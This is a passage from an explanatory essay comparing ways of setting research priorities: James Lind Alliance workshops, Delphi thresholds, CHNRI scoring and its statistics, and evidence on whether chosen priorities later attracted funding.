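Because only three rankings are added together, one small group can greatly change a question's overall position. If all three groups rank a question fifth, its total is 15. If one of them ranks it 20th instead, the total rises to 30, the same as for a question ranked tenth by all three.

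Fellenor (2021) notes that organisers usually run the technique with homogeneous groups. The JLA mixes the groups on purpose. People in a mixed group can learn from each other before they decide, whereas survey respondents can only use what they already know.

In the palliative care exercise, the workshop changed the order greatly. Survey respondents had rated adequate pain relief the most important of all 79 questions, but the workshop placed it 22nd out of 24. Care for people with multiple health conditions rose to fifth, after professionals had ranked it 20th in the survey and people with lived experience had ranked it 33rd.

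Hudson and colleagues report that pain relief fell in the ranking but don't give a reason. The participants may have persuaded each other that doctors already know how to relieve most pain and that the real difficulty is getting care to people in time. Or the 20 workshop participants may have happened to differ from the 626 survey respondents. The two stages also set different tasks, since a survey respondent can rate every question as a very high priority, while a workshop has to put something last.

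The JLA accepts that different people on a different day could produce a different result. Organisers could measure this variation by running two workshops on the same shortlist. This would require a second venue and another 20 participants, but readers would then know how far to trust the ranking.

### The Delphi method and what counts as consensus

A Delphi exercise needs no meeting, and its anonymous rounds typically run like this:

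1. The organisers send a panel the candidate questions, or ask the panel to suggest them in an opening round.
2. Each panellist rates every question privately, often from 1 (unimportant) to 9 (critical).
3. The organisers send each panellist their own ratings and a summary of everyone else's, sometimes with anonymous comments.
4. The panellists rate the questions again and may change their minds.
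5. After two or three rounds, the organisers retain the questions that meet their definition of consensus.

A common definition is that at least 70% of the panel rate the question 7, 8 or 9. Some organisers also require that few panellists, say under 15%, rate it 1, 2 or 3. These figures are conventions, and another organiser could reasonably choose 60% or 80%.

The choice of threshold sets the length of the list. Suppose a panel of 50 has rated 60 candidate questions, with these results:

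| Share of the panel that must rate a question 7 to 9 | Questions retained |
|---|---|
| 60% | 38 |
| 70% | 24 |
| 80% | 11 |
| 90% | 3 |

The panel's ratings are the same in every row, so an organiser who picks the threshold after seeing them is choosing which questions to retain, even though the report will describe the result as the panel's consensus. Publishing the threshold before the first round prevents this, but it doesn't ensure a list of sensible length, because nobody can know in advance how generously the panel will rate. A panel that rates most questions highly could retain 50 of the 60.

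A threshold also discards information about how strongly people feel. If 72% of the panel rate a question 7 and the rest rate it 6, it passes. If 68% rate another question 9 and the rest rate it 6, it fails, although its average rating is higher.

Small panels make the threshold unreliable. If 60% of all the experts in a field would rate a question 7 or above, it should miss a 70% threshold. But it would still pass about 38% of the time with ten panellists picked at random, and less than 3% of the time with 100.

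Dropouts can create consensus without anyone changing their mind. If the threshold is 70%, a question supported by 40 of 60 panellists fails with 67%. If six of the 20 opponents drop out before the next round, the question passes with 40 of 54, or 74%. Organisers can check for this by recalculating the early rounds using only the panellists who stayed to the end. If the questions that eventually passed were already over the threshold in the recalculated rounds, the dropouts may have produced the consensus.

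### One hundred questions for conservation and 80 for biosecurity

Conservation scientists have mostly wanted longer lists that cover a whole field. William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge led the best-known exercise, which aimed to close the gap between what academics study and what conservationists need to know. According to the British Ecological Society's *100 Questions to Conserve Global Biodiversity*, 761 conservationists and 12 academics came up with 2,291 questions. An email vote cut these to a shortlist. Then 44 people met in Cambridge for two days, working partly in parallel sessions, and chose the final 100, about one in 23 of the original questions.

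With a Delphi threshold, the length of the list depends on the ratings, but here the organisers aimed for a round number. The parallel sessions make such a long list manageable because each small group can go through one topic carefully. However, most participants never discuss most of the questions, so a final session with everyone present has to compare questions across topics.

In *80 questions for UK biological security*, Kemp, Aldridge and colleagues (2021) applied a similar procedure to risks including pandemics, engineered organisms and the deliberate misuse of biology. A panel of six experts, including Sutherland, invited 59 people. The 41 who accepted came from universities, government agencies, other institutes, one business and Parliament. Each had to submit five to 25 questions after consulting colleagues, and together they consulted 168 more people. The organisers merged overlapping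 questions, leaving 450 in six categories.

The participants then voted by choosing the top 10% of questions in each category they knew enough about. This kept people from voting on subjects they didn't understand, but it gave generalists a say in more categories. Of the 32 people who voted, seven voted in only one category and eight voted in all six.

Thirty-five of the participants met for a day in July 2019. In the morning, small groups cut and reworded the questions in each category. In the afternoon, two larger groups sorted the remaining 173 into 80 gold, 47 silver and 46 bronze. The whole workshop then replaced 11 of the gold questions with 11 lower-ranked ones. The organisers had defined gold questions as those likely to reach "the final 100", so they seem to have started with a higher target.

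The facilitators sought consensus on each question and used majority voting only in the last session. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may not endorse every question on the list.

### What goes wrong and what organisers can do about it

A confident speaker can sway a group. Jongsma and colleagues interviewed 30 people who took part in a Dutch JLA partnership on childhood arthritis. Some said that a few participants had pressed their views disproportionately hard, although most people felt respected. Only six of the 30 had attended the final workshop, so the interviews provide more evidence about the steering group than about the ranking.

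To limit dominance by any participant, the JLA has people rank the questions before the meeting and speak in turn during it, leaves titles off name badges, and uses neutral outside facilitators. In the biosecurity exercise, by contrast, the facilitators were experts with views of their own, from the panel that had chosen the participants.

The JLA's measures are sensible, but the evidence for them is mostly the experience of people who run workshops. Organisers could easily test them by collecting everyone's private ranking before and after the discussion. If the final order is much closer to one person's first ranking than to anyone else's, that person may have dominated the discussion. The anonymity of the Delphi method prevents this kind of influence, though participants can't question each other.

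Merging gives the organisers a less visible influence. The JLA guidebook includes an example from a partnership on mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos. One bereaved carer praised internet support groups and an attentive family doctor. Another was grateful for home visits from a hospice nurse who was always available by phone, and a patient liked having numbers to ring. The organisers turned these comments into a question about whether weekly telephone support during chemotherapy reduces hospital admissions, side effects and anxiety. None of the three comments mentions chemotherapy, weekly calls or hospital admissions. Other submissions may have, since the guidebook prints only a sample, but the question participants later voted for was quite different from what these three people had written.

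The JLA itself calls this stage subjective. *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership* (Madden and Morley, 2016) also reports difficulty categorising submissions in a partnership on pressure ulcers, as Jongsma and colleagues note. The usual remedy is to have the steering group review the merged questions and to publish the original submissions beside them. Publication lets outsiders spot a bad merger, as in the mesothelioma example, but only after the vote. A better check would be for two people to merge the same submissions separately and compare their questions before anyone votes.

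Discussion also tends to favour broad questions, because everybody can see their own concern in them and there is less to object to. In the palliative care ranking, the question about meeting all of a person's needs came fourth. One of the most specific questions came last. It was about whether drug companies or researchers could change medicines to make them easier for families and staff to give at home. The pattern isn't perfect, since a fairly specific question about training families came seventh, but Hudson and colleagues describe their priorities as broad themes, with the research questions still to be worked out.

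Participants may also broaden questions during the workshop. The JLA warns that some suggest merging two questions to free a place in the top ten, and advises steering groups to decide beforehand whether to allow this.

Organisers can also require a format. The JLA recommends PICO where possible, which means naming the population, intervention, comparison and outcome. Kemp and colleagues asked for a subject, an intervention and a measurable outcome in every question, but their final list includes "What new biological security challenges and opportunities are posed by new genetic codes?", which has neither an intervention nor a measurable outcome. Requiring a format for submissions is evidently not enough, and organisers need to apply it again to the final wording. They can test each question by asking the group what result would count as an answer. If nobody can describe one, the question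 needs splitting.

The last problem is that a group can reach agreement by dropping whatever its members disagree about. The way the JLA usually combines the interim rankings can do this without any discussion. To give patients and clinicians equal influence whatever their numbers, the organisers rank the questions separately for each group, give points for each position and add up the points. With 60 questions, first place earns 60 points and last place earns one. A question that patients rank first and clinicians rank 55th gets 60 + 6 = 66 points. A question that both groups rank 25th gets 36 + 36 = 72 and finishes ahead, although neither group considers it especially important.

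The JLA acknowledges that some partnerships have lost questions this way. Its remedy is to shortlist each group's favourites separately. A partnership on adult social work shortlisted the top ten questions from each of its three groups, which gave 21 different questions because some overlapped. A partnership on type 2 diabetes did much the same because patients and clinicians disagreed markedly. It then checked the top ten from black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents, which added one question.

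Separate shortlisting ensures that disputed questions reach the workshop, but not that they rank high enough there to be retained. In the palliative care survey, people with lived experience ranked managing restlessness and confusion at the end of life eighth, while professionals ranked it 24th. Professionals ranked the barriers to acting on patients' wishes sixth, while people with lived experience ranked them 30th. Separate shortlisting got both questions to the workshop, where they finished 18th and 19th. A published top ten would have left them out, along with pain relief.

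The partnership's advisers with lived experience noticed this and pressed successfully for all 24 questions to be published. Publishing the full ranking, with each group's separate ranks beside it, is probably the best remedy available. It doesn't settle the dispute, but it lets funders who care most about what patients want see how patients ranked the questions.

### When discussion works better than scoring

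Discussion is most useful when the participants know different things that bear on the choice. A nurse may know that a treatment is impractical at night, and a patient may know that its side effects stop people from taking it. If they vote separately in a survey, neither will learn what the other knows. If everyone has a similar background and has read the same literature, discussion is less likely to change their minds for good reasons.

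Discussion also helps when the questions still need work. People in a meeting can notice that two questions overlap, or that one is ambiguous, and reword it on the spot. Scorers can only rate the wording they are given, and two of them may score the same question differently because they understood it differently.

A workshop can handle only a short list of questions, and the JLA's limit of 30 for one day seems realistic. Sutherland's exercise handled more only because it held an email vote first and then spent two days on the rest. A meeting is unlikely to achieve much if organisers have hundreds of candidate questions and no time for a preliminary vote.

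Participants must also be free to disagree in front of each other. Junior staff may not contradict the head of their department, and a researcher may hesitate to criticise a funder's favourite topic. A Delphi exercise is safer when such pressures are strong. Otherwise, meeting in person may also build relationships between researchers and the officials who might use the results, as Kemp and colleagues expected their exercise to do.

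Finally, discussion suits exercises whose organisers don't need to justify every position on the list. Readers can see that pain relief fell from first place to 22nd, but not why. A funder that has to defend its choices to people who did not take part needs a record of the reasons for each one, which is easier to provide if participants have scored every question against stated criteria.

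## Choosing by scoring against criteria

Participants can rate each candidate question separately on several criteria, such as whether a study could answer it and how many people would benefit, instead of judging it as a whole. The organisers then combine the ratings into a score, and how they combine them can determine which questions they retain.

### The CHNRI method step by step

The best-known scoring procedure is the CHNRI method. Rudan, Gibson and colleagues, in *Setting Priorities in Global Child Health Research Investments* (2008), wrote guidelines for it, aimed mainly at governments and large funders. An exercise runs like this:

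1. A small team of managers, who represent the funders, defines the context: whose health, which disease, which places, how many years, and how much risk the funders will accept.
2. The managers choose the criteria. The five standard ones are answerability (could an ethical study answer the question?), effectiveness (would the resulting treatment or programme work?), deliverability (could it reach the people who need it?), potential to reduce the burden of disease, and effect on equity.
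3. Experts propose questions. The organisers merge duplicates and reword any question that experts could not score.
4. Each expert, working alone, judges every question against every criterion. They enter 1 for yes, 0 for no and 0.5 if they know the subject but are undecided. If they don't know enough to judge, they leave a blank.
5. The managers turn the answers into a score for each criterion, combine these into a priority score and rank the questions.

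In the original version, experts answered three yes-or-no questions for each criterion, 15 in total. Several later exercises have used one question per criterion.

The criterion score is the mean of the answers given:

criterion score = sum of the answers / number of answers

Suppose ten experts judge whether a question is answerable. Five enter 1, two enter 0.5, one enters 0 and two leave it blank. The score is (5 + 1 + 0) / 8 = 0.75. Counting the blanks as zeros would lower it to 0.60 and penalise the question for being unfamiliar.

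Leaving blank answers out of the score can rank an obscure question above one with much wider support. If only five of 50 experts feel able to judge a question and all five say yes, it scores 1.00, while a question that 45 support and five reject scores 0.90. The five may well be the people who work on the obscure topic. Organisers should therefore publish the number of answers behind each score.

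The priority score is the mean of the criterion scores, or a weighted mean if some criteria matter more than others:

priority score = (C1 + C2 + … + Cn) / n

weighted priority score = (w1C1 + w2C2 + … + wnCn) / (w1 + w2 + … + wn)

Here C1 to Cn are the criterion scores and w1 to wn are their weights.

The experts don't discuss the questions at any stage. Rudan says he wanted to stop managers and people with strong opinions from influencing everyone else, which he thought could happen in a Delphi exercise. He also argues that a group's combined opinion is useful only if its members are diverse and judge independently.

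### What average expert agreement measures

Many organisers also publish the average expert agreement for each question. For each criterion, they take the share of scorers who gave the most common answer, then average these shares:

average expert agreement = (1/Q) × Σ (scorers who gave the most common answer / all scorers)

Q is the number of judgements each scorer made about the question, and Σ means the sum over those judgements. If 18, 14 and 10 of 20 scorers gave the most common answer on three criteria, the agreement is (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.70.

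This figure measures how much experts agree, not whether they support an option. If 18 of 20 experts say a treatment would not work, agreement on that criterion is 0.90, the same as if 18 had said it would. Experts can also agree on something false, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy. *Research Priorities for the Intersection of Alcohol and HIV/AIDS* adds that it doesn't indicate statistical significance.

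The agreement score also does not allow for chance. With three possible answers, it cannot fall below one third, even if everyone answers at random. In *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Mortality and Morbidity of Childhood Diarrhoeal Disease*, Wazny, Zipursky and colleagues (2013) reported a median agreement of 0.56 across 466 questions, meaning that only a little over half of the experts gave the same answer on a typical question.

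Rudan and colleagues originally recommended kappa, a statistic that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Wazny and colleagues rejected it because they thought it impossible to rule out chance with many scorers and few possible answers. That is a poor reason to use average expert agreement instead, because that measure doesn't correct for chance. The organisers of the alcohol exercise used average expert agreement because blank and undecided answers made kappa unsuitable, which is a better reason.

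Blanks also make average expert agreement hard to compare, because exercises count them differently. Suppose that 24 of 50 scorers say yes, six say no and 20 leave a blank. Dividing by all scorers gives 24/50 = 0.48. Dividing by those who answered, as in *Research Priorities on the Relationship between Wasting and Stunting*, gives 24/30 = 0.80. *Identification of priorities for improvement of medication safety in primary care* counts "unaware" as an answer, so a high figure could mean that most scorers chose "unaware".

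Song, Adeloye and colleagues (2024), in *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, tried a measure of agreement based on entropy, which takes account of all the answers and not just the most common one. This measure can fall even when the experts are less sharply opposed. It is 0.51 if 60% say yes and 40% say no, but 0.39 if 60% say yes, 20% say no and 20% are undecided. Publishing the number of each answer would be simpler and more informative than either statistic.

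### Weighting the criteria

Suppose that experts have scored two questions on three criteria:

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Equal weights | Third weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.667 | 0.60 |
| Question B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

With equal weights, question A leads question B by 0.667 to 0.65. Doubling the third weight lowers A's score to (0.90 + 0.70 + 2 × 0.40) / 4 = 0.60, while B stays at 0.65 and wins. B wins whenever the third criterion counts more than 1.2 times as much as each of the others. Few people could say with confidence whether equity, for example, deserves a weight of 1.1 or 1.3.

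Rudan and colleagues suggest asking a wider group of stakeholders to set the weights by dividing an imaginary $100 among the criteria. In their example, a question scores 60%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 80% on five criteria, for an unweighted score of 70%. The stakeholders assign the criteria $15, $15, $15, $30 and $25, which lowers the score to 69.5%.

They present weighting as a way to involve people who lack the expertise to score the questions. But people who only set weights have limited influence. They can't propose a question or dispute an expert's answer, and their weights barely change the overall score of a question that scores similarly on every criterion. An organiser who wants to know what patients want studied still has to ask them.

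Stakeholders can also set a minimum score for each criterion. If the minimum for the third criterion is 0.50, question A is excluded whatever the weights. Minimum scores suit criteria such as whether a study would be ethical, where good scores on other criteria can't make up for failure.

Wazny and colleagues weighted all criteria equally because they had no empirical basis for choosing other weights. Equal weighting is still a choice, and its effect depends on how the managers divide the criteria. The original guidelines treat affordability and sustainability as parts of deliverability. If managers make each a separate criterion, the ease of delivering a treatment counts three times. Organisers can calculate the ranking under several plausible sets of weights and report which questions rank highly under all of them.

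Scores are hard to compare when questions are scored against different criteria. In the diarrhoea exercise, ten teams of experts covered different subjects, and the team on monitoring and evaluation revised some of the criteria because the standard ones did not fit its questions. That team then produced seven of the top eight questions and ten of the top 20. The combined ranking can't show whether its questions were better or its criteria were easier to satisfy.

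### Adding or multiplying

The CHNRI method averages the criterion scores. Other organisers multiply them, as in one survey on AI safety that multiplies importance by tractability. The two methods can rank questions differently. Suppose one question has ratings of 5 and 3 out of 5, and another has 4 and 4. Both average 4, but the first has a product of 15 and the second 16. Multiplication favours balanced ratings, and one very low rating greatly reduces the total score.

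Multiplying scores makes sense when every criterion is a step that has to succeed. Rudan and colleagues describe such a chain, in which research produces knowledge, the knowledge leads to a treatment, and the treatment reaches patients and reduces disease. If no one can deliver the treatment, the earlier steps don't reduce disease. A question that scores 1.00 on four criteria and 0 on deliverability has a product of zero, but its mean is 0.80, high enough to reach the top of many lists. The minimum scores partly correct this weakness of the mean.

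Multiplying CHNRI scores would not give the probability of success, because each score is the average of the experts' answers. If every expert thinks a treatment has a 60% chance of working and therefore answers yes, the score is 1.00. Equity is a benefit in its own right, so adding its score is more natural than multiplying by it. Research that helps rich and poor patients equally is still worth something, even if it scores zero on equity.

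Organisers who multiply ratings must also choose the scale carefully, because it can change the ranking. Suppose one question is rated 5 and 1 on two criteria, and another is rated 2 and 2. On a scale from 1 to 5, the first question wins by 5 to 4. If the same scale runs from 0 to 4, the ratings become 4 and 0 against 1 and 1, and the second question wins by 1 to 0. Adding the ratings gives the same order on both scales. To give one criterion more weight when multiplying, organisers have to raise its ratings to a power, because doubling them would double every product and leave the order unchanged.

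### Pooling people or counting groups equally

Suppose that 60 academics, 30 company researchers and 10 officials rate two questions from 1 to 5, with these average ratings:

| | Academics (60) | Company researchers (30) | Officials (10) | All 100 people pooled | Groups counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question C | 3.5 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.78 | 3.70 |
| Question D | 3.8 | 3.4 | 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.90 |

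C ranks first when the organisers average everyone's ratings together, although both the academics and the officials prefer D. The 30 company researchers rate C so far above D that their ratings outweigh those of the other 70 people. If the organisers instead average the three group means, D ranks first.

Pooling gives most influence to whichever group sent the most people, which may depend only on whose mailing list the organisers used. Counting groups equally gives each official six times the influence of each academic and makes the result sensitive to a few people. If three of the ten officials had each rated D two points lower, the questions would have tied at 3.70. Organisers should choose the rule before they see the ratings and publish each group's mean. A few exercises look at groups separately, and *Priorities for family physician and general practitioner recruitment and retention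 in Singapore*, for example, analysed public and private doctors' scores both separately and together.

Yoshida and colleagues provide a rare comparison of groups that scored the same questions against the same criteria. They reanalysed a CHNRI exercise on newborn health in which 91 people had scored 205 questions. The 61 researchers' top 20 questions and the 30 other participants' top 20 had ten in common. The top 20 lists of the 53 people based in high-income countries and the 38 based elsewhere shared only eight. Two lists of 20 chosen at random would share about two. All four groups ranked the same question first.

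People based in poorer countries also gave higher scores, with a median of 72 out of 100 against 57 for people in richer countries. The gap was widest for equity (72 against 48). This doesn't distort the ranking if everyone scores every question. But if people in richer countries leave a question blank because they don't know the local conditions, that question's score comes mostly from the more generous group and rises for that reason alone.

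### How many experts a panel needs

According to Rudan, reviewers of CHNRI papers often objected that another group of experts would have produced a substantially different ranking. Yoshida and colleagues tested this with the same newborn data. They drew random panels of 15 to 90 people from the 91 scorers, with 1,000 panels of each size, and allowed the same person to appear more than once in a panel. They compared each panel's ranking with that of all 91 scorers.

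| Panel size | Questions shared with the full group's top 20 (median) |
|---|---|
| 15 | 12 |
| 50 | 14 |
| 55 | 15 |
| 90 | 16 |

The overlap rose until the panel had about 55 people and changed little after that. The ranking of all 205 questions stabilized with slightly fewer people. With 45, its median rank correlation with the full group's ranking was 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that 45 to 55 experts are enough for a highly reproducible result.

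This is a useful guide to when more scorers stop adding much, but it doesn't mean the top 20 is fixed. A panel of 55 typically missed five of the full group's 20 questions. Two separate panels of 55 would probably differ by more, because both would vary by chance. The correlation of 0.95 is less reassuring than it sounds, because it partly reflects the easy task of telling excellent questions from hopeless ones, while organisers care most about the order near the cut-off. Yoshida and colleagues acknowledge that their standard for a stable list, 15 shared questions out of 20, was arbitrary.

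All these figures come from one exercise. A panel might need more people if the questions were closer in quality, or fewer if some were obviously better. Many exercises have had far fewer than 45 scorers, including two earlier CHNRI exercises on childhood diarrhoea that had 10 and 13 participants.

The simulation also can't show what happens when the people who reply differ from those who don't. In *Global research priorities to accelerate programming to improve early childhood development*, organisers asked 348 experts for research questions, and 74 responded. Song and colleagues emailed nearly 1,000 members and affiliates of a professional society and got 42 scorers. If people with a stake in the topic are more likely to reply, a larger panel recruited in the same way will have the same bias.

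### Starting from evidence instead of opinions

Participants using the combined approach matrix start from the evidence, whereas a CHNRI exercise doesn't give scorers a review of it. They fill in a grid of 20 cells for one disease at a time. One side of the grid has five headings: the size of the problem, its causes, existing knowledge about treatments, their cost-effectiveness, and current spending. The other has the four levels at which people could act: households and communities, the health service, other sectors, and government policy.

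Participants enter the best available information in each cell of the matrix. An empty cell may show where research is missing. According to the Health Research Council of New Zealand's *Health Research Priority-Setting for New Zealand*, a later version adds equity, so participants repeat the work for different social groups, which the Council calls highly time-consuming. Yoshida found that only 2% of exercises used the matrix. Because it doesn't rank anything, it is better suited to preparing scorers than to replacing them, if organisers can manage the work.

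Value-of-information analysis does produce a ranking, based on how much research would improve a decision. The basic formula gives the value of removing all uncertainty:

value of perfect information = E[max V] − max E[V]

V is the value of an option, "max" means picking the best option, and E means averaging over the possible facts, weighted by probability. The decision-maker chooses after learning the facts in the first term and before learning them in the second.

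Suppose a health service uses a treatment worth £1,000 per patient after costs. A new treatment is equally likely to be worth £1,400 or £400, an average of £900, so without more research the service keeps the old one and gets £1,000. If a study revealed the new treatment's true value, the service would switch half the time and get 0.5 × £1,400 + 0.5 × £1,000 = £1,200 on average. The most that any study of the question could be worth is therefore £200 per patient, or £2 million for 10,000 patients. A £3 million trial would be a waste of money, but a £500,000 trial might be worthwhile, depending on how much of the uncertainty it removed.

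Now suppose the new treatment is worth either £1,000 or £0. The gap is the same, but the new treatment can never beat the old one, so the information is worth nothing. Experts who score questions by how much remains unknown could easily miss this.

The analysis requires a definite decision, known options and credible probabilities. Economists can usually supply these for a trial that compares two treatments, but can hardly do so for basic research that might lead to a treatment nobody has thought of. The analysis also leaves out anything the analysts haven't put a value on. A sensible compromise is to have experts score the full list, then analyse the few high-ranking questions that compare existing options.

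### How far to trust the scores

The strongest argument for scoring is that readers can check the result and disagree with part of it. Song and colleagues published every criterion score for their top 20 questions on pandemics, so a reader who thinks equity belongs elsewhere can simply remove it:

| Rank and subject | Priority score (95% confidence interval) | Equity score | Mean of the other four criteria |
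|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Producing more vaccines and medicines in poorer countries | 0.860 (0.805–0.900) | 0.923 | 0.84 |
| 2. Better support from international organisations | 0.838 (0.783–0.884) | 0.951 | 0.81 |
| 3. Faster and more accurate surveillance | 0.834 (0.778–0.883) | 0.700 | 0.87 |

Without equity, surveillance overtakes both of the questions above it. Readers of a workshop's top ten can't do this calculation.

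Supporters also call scoring replicable. Yoshida uses the word to mean that a method is described in enough detail for others to apply it in the same way. This is an advantage over a loosely described consultation, but it doesn't guarantee that other experts would reach the same ranking. The newborn data suggest that they would agree on most of the top 20.

Scores with two or three decimal places look more exact than they are. In the pandemic exercise, even the intervals of the first- and seventh-ranked questions overlap. The exact order therefore deserves little confidence, although overlap doesn't prove that two questions are equally good, particularly when the same people scored both. In the diarrhoea exercise, 466 questions had scores between 36.95 and 95.63, so the average gap between adjacent scores was about 0.13 points. If one of 20 scorers changed a no to a yes on one of five criteria,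 the question would gain a full point and rise about eight places on average.

Organisers can show this uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random panels from their scorers, as Yoshida and colleagues did, and reporting how often each question reaches the top group. *Is the brain's perception of ideas an underappreciated human sense?*, an editor's commentary, calls for confidence intervals to become standard.

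Those calculations treat the scorers as independent, which is a more serious weakness. Experts who score alone can't pressure each other, but they may have trained in the same departments and read the same journals, so they can make the same mistakes. Yoshida lists the influence of ongoing research on scores as a disadvantage of the method. Statisticians can estimate how many independent opinions a panel is worth:

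effective number of scorers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of scorers and r is the correlation between any two scorers' errors. With r = 0.1, 45 scorers are equivalent to 8.3 independent ones, and doubling the panel to 90 raises that only to 9.1. Recruiting people with different backgrounds would help much more. Another safeguard is to limit the number of responses from each institution. In *Co-creation and priority setting for applied and implementation research in One Health*, a Kenyan exercise on human and animal health, some experts from the same institution agreed on a single response.

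Finally, the usual criteria favour short, easy projects. In *A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema*, a question counts as answerable only if researchers could finish the studies by 2030. The exercise also left out the standard criterion on reducing the burden of disease, so a slow project couldn't regain the lost points through a larger expected benefit. *Improving equity in respiratory disease outcomes in Africa using data-driven tools* lists seven typical criteria for its planned exercise. Five of them (answerability, feasibility, timeliness, deliverability and sustainability) concern whether people can do the research or use the results.

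Even on the standard criterion for burden, a very large benefit earns little extra credit. In the original guidelines' example, experts say whether the research could remove at least 5%, 10% and 15% of the burden, so a question that could remove 15% gets the same score as one that could remove 80%. Rudan and colleagues also suggest that funders choose the set of projects with the highest total score that their budget allows. Four projects that score 0.50 each would beat one project that scores 0.90 and costs as much as all four.

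The diarrhoea results fit this pattern. The highest-ranked question about discovering a new treatment or vaccine came 23rd, and the next came 65th. The experts may have been right to rank these questions low, because cheap oral rehydration treatment already worked but median coverage was only about 31%. Getting it to more children could plausibly save more lives within 15 years than searching for something new. But with these criteria, discovery research would probably have ranked low even if it had been the better investment.

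Funders can avoid this by ranking long-term and short-term research separately and deciding in advance how much to spend on each. Wazny and colleagues published a separate top 20 for discovery that these funders could use. Scorers could also estimate the chance of success and the size of the benefit separately. A project with a 20% chance of removing half of a disease's burden would then rank above one with a 90% chance of removing 5%, because its expected reduction is 10%, compared with 4.5%.

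## Checking what became of the chosen priorities

Participants in a priority-setting exercise usually hope it will lead to research that would not have happened otherwise, but few organisers check whether it does. *Health research priority setting in selected high income countries* (Bryant, Sanson-Fisher and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 11 exercises from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States and found that none had systematically assessed what came of its priorities. The organisers of a later Canadian exercise on myeloma, a blood cancer, still noted little evidence of practical results beyond publishing the list (*How should multiple myeloma research change in a patient-oriented world?*).

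### How many JLA priorities led to research

The largest count is in a dissertation, *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, in which Tatum coded 525 priorities from JLA top tens and tested which of their features were associated with later success. About 17% had led to funded research, which Tatum defined as research under way or completed. The share rose to 45% for translational work, a wider category that also included smaller steps such as a funded doctoral project or a commissioning brief, in which a funder invites proposals on a topic. The average top ten had 1.67 priorities with funded research and 4.33 with follow-on work of any kind.

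The 17% is closest to "under way" among the four steps of completion. The 45% is harder to place, because a funder can issue a commissioning brief and receive no proposal worth funding. Neither figure measures how many questions researchers answered.

Both figures are probably too low. A study is recorded only if somebody connects it with the priority, and a researcher could study the same question without having heard of the partnership. Nobody was clearly responsible for keeping track either. According to Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, that responsibility could have belonged to the JLA, the partnerships, the researchers or the funders. Priorities from recent partnerships will also have had little time to attract a grant. Some errors may inflate the figures, since researchers can say a study addresses a broad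 priority when it barely touches it.

Tatum found that priorities led to funded research more often when they ranked near the top of a list, and when they specified all four elements of PICO, the format the JLA recommends. Priorities that asked a single question led to translational work more often than those that combined several, but 92.6% of the priorities asked one question, so this comparison depends on only about 39 that asked more. Tatum's summary gives the direction of these associations but not their size.

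Rewriting a vague priority in PICO form might help it to win money, but the association could have other causes. PICO suits questions about treatments, and priorities about evaluating treatments also did better in Tatum's data. Treatment trials are easier for a checker to find than small interview studies because they appear in public registries. The subject of a priority could therefore explain both its wording and its recorded success. A question may also reach first place because many doctors and patients already care about it, and researchers might have studied it anyway. Some of the associations may be due to chance, because about one in 20 tests of irrelevant features will look significant at the usual threshold. Splitting a double question is still sensible, since it takes little effort and makes the priority easier to follow up.

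### What helped priorities to get funding

In April and May 2019, Staley and colleagues interviewed 20 people who were familiar with 25 JLA partnerships between them. Thirteen had led a partnership, and three were patients who had attended a workshop. The other four, three researchers and a funder, had worked with the finished lists. The interviews show how some priorities reached funders, but not how often this happened.

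Having an organisation that would keep promoting the list helped. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a bacterial skin infection. The Eczema Society supported the eczema partnership, but no organisation existed for cellulitis, and too few people were willing to carry on the work. By the time they published, many steering groups were exhausted and had run out of funding.

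Partnership leaders found that inviting outside funders to steering group meetings could start a relationship but was not enough to influence the funders' decisions. This weakens the case for giving funders a seat, unless somebody keeps working with them afterwards. Leaders found it more useful to help funders develop calls for proposals on particular priorities. For example, Parkinson's UK worked with Marie Curie and other charities whose top ten priorities also included a question about managing incontinence.

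Somebody also has to turn a broad priority into a question that a study can answer, preferably with the people who proposed it. One funder issued a call without consulting anyone from the partnership, and worded it so poorly that nobody could write a suitable proposal. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a British public funder, responded to a priority on continence in disabled children by asking for a survey of what the health service did. Parents who were helping with an application pointed out that this would miss what families did for themselves. The team added that to its proposal and won the grant, and two parents became co-investigators.

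Some problems were beyond the organisers' control. The partnership on Lyme disease, where doctors and patients disagree about the chronic form, could not persuade any clinical researchers to join its steering group. Seven years later, no British research had addressed its priorities. Other charities offered money but received few good proposals, apparently because researchers lacked the skills or the interest. The MS Society overcame this by planning a clinical trial with research groups, which an American charity eventually paid for.

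This advice is useful, but most of it comes from people judging their own work, and the two researchers who ran the study had long experience of developing or supporting JLA partnerships. A partnership with an energetic charity may also have had a subject that funders already liked.

By their own accounts, the researchers tended to use a top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a priority or dropped a topic because it was missing from a list, though the sample included too few researchers to show that this never happens. A list could also affect funding without changing anyone's plans, if a reviewer choosing between two good applications prefers the one on a JLA priority. But if the same study would have been funded anyway, it is a mistake to count it as a success of the list.

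### Following one list closely

In January 2017, a JLA partnership agreed on ten research priorities for cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that mainly damages the lungs and digestive system. In *Do current clinical trials in cystic fibrosis match the priorities of patients*, Kalaitzis, Rowbotham and colleagues searched PubMed and four trial registries for trials dating from January 2016 to September 2017 and compared each one with the list. Of 193 trials, 63 (33%) addressed at least one priority. Twenty-five of these were about ways to help people keep up with their treatment, and only two were about whether exercise could replace chest physiotherapy.

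Kalaitzis and colleagues call this a mismatch between trials and the community's priorities. The mismatch can't be evidence that researchers ignored the list, because they must have planned most of these trials before it existed. The 33% is more useful as a baseline. If somebody repeated the search for a later period and found that 50% of trials matched, the list would be one possible explanation for the rise.

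The Cystic Fibrosis Trust, a British charity that helped to run the exercise, kept its own account. The Cystic Fibrosis Trust's *You said, we did*, a progress report from December 2021, says that the Trust had spent over £10 million on the priorities and attracted another £13 million from other funders. Two projects have a particularly clear link to the list:

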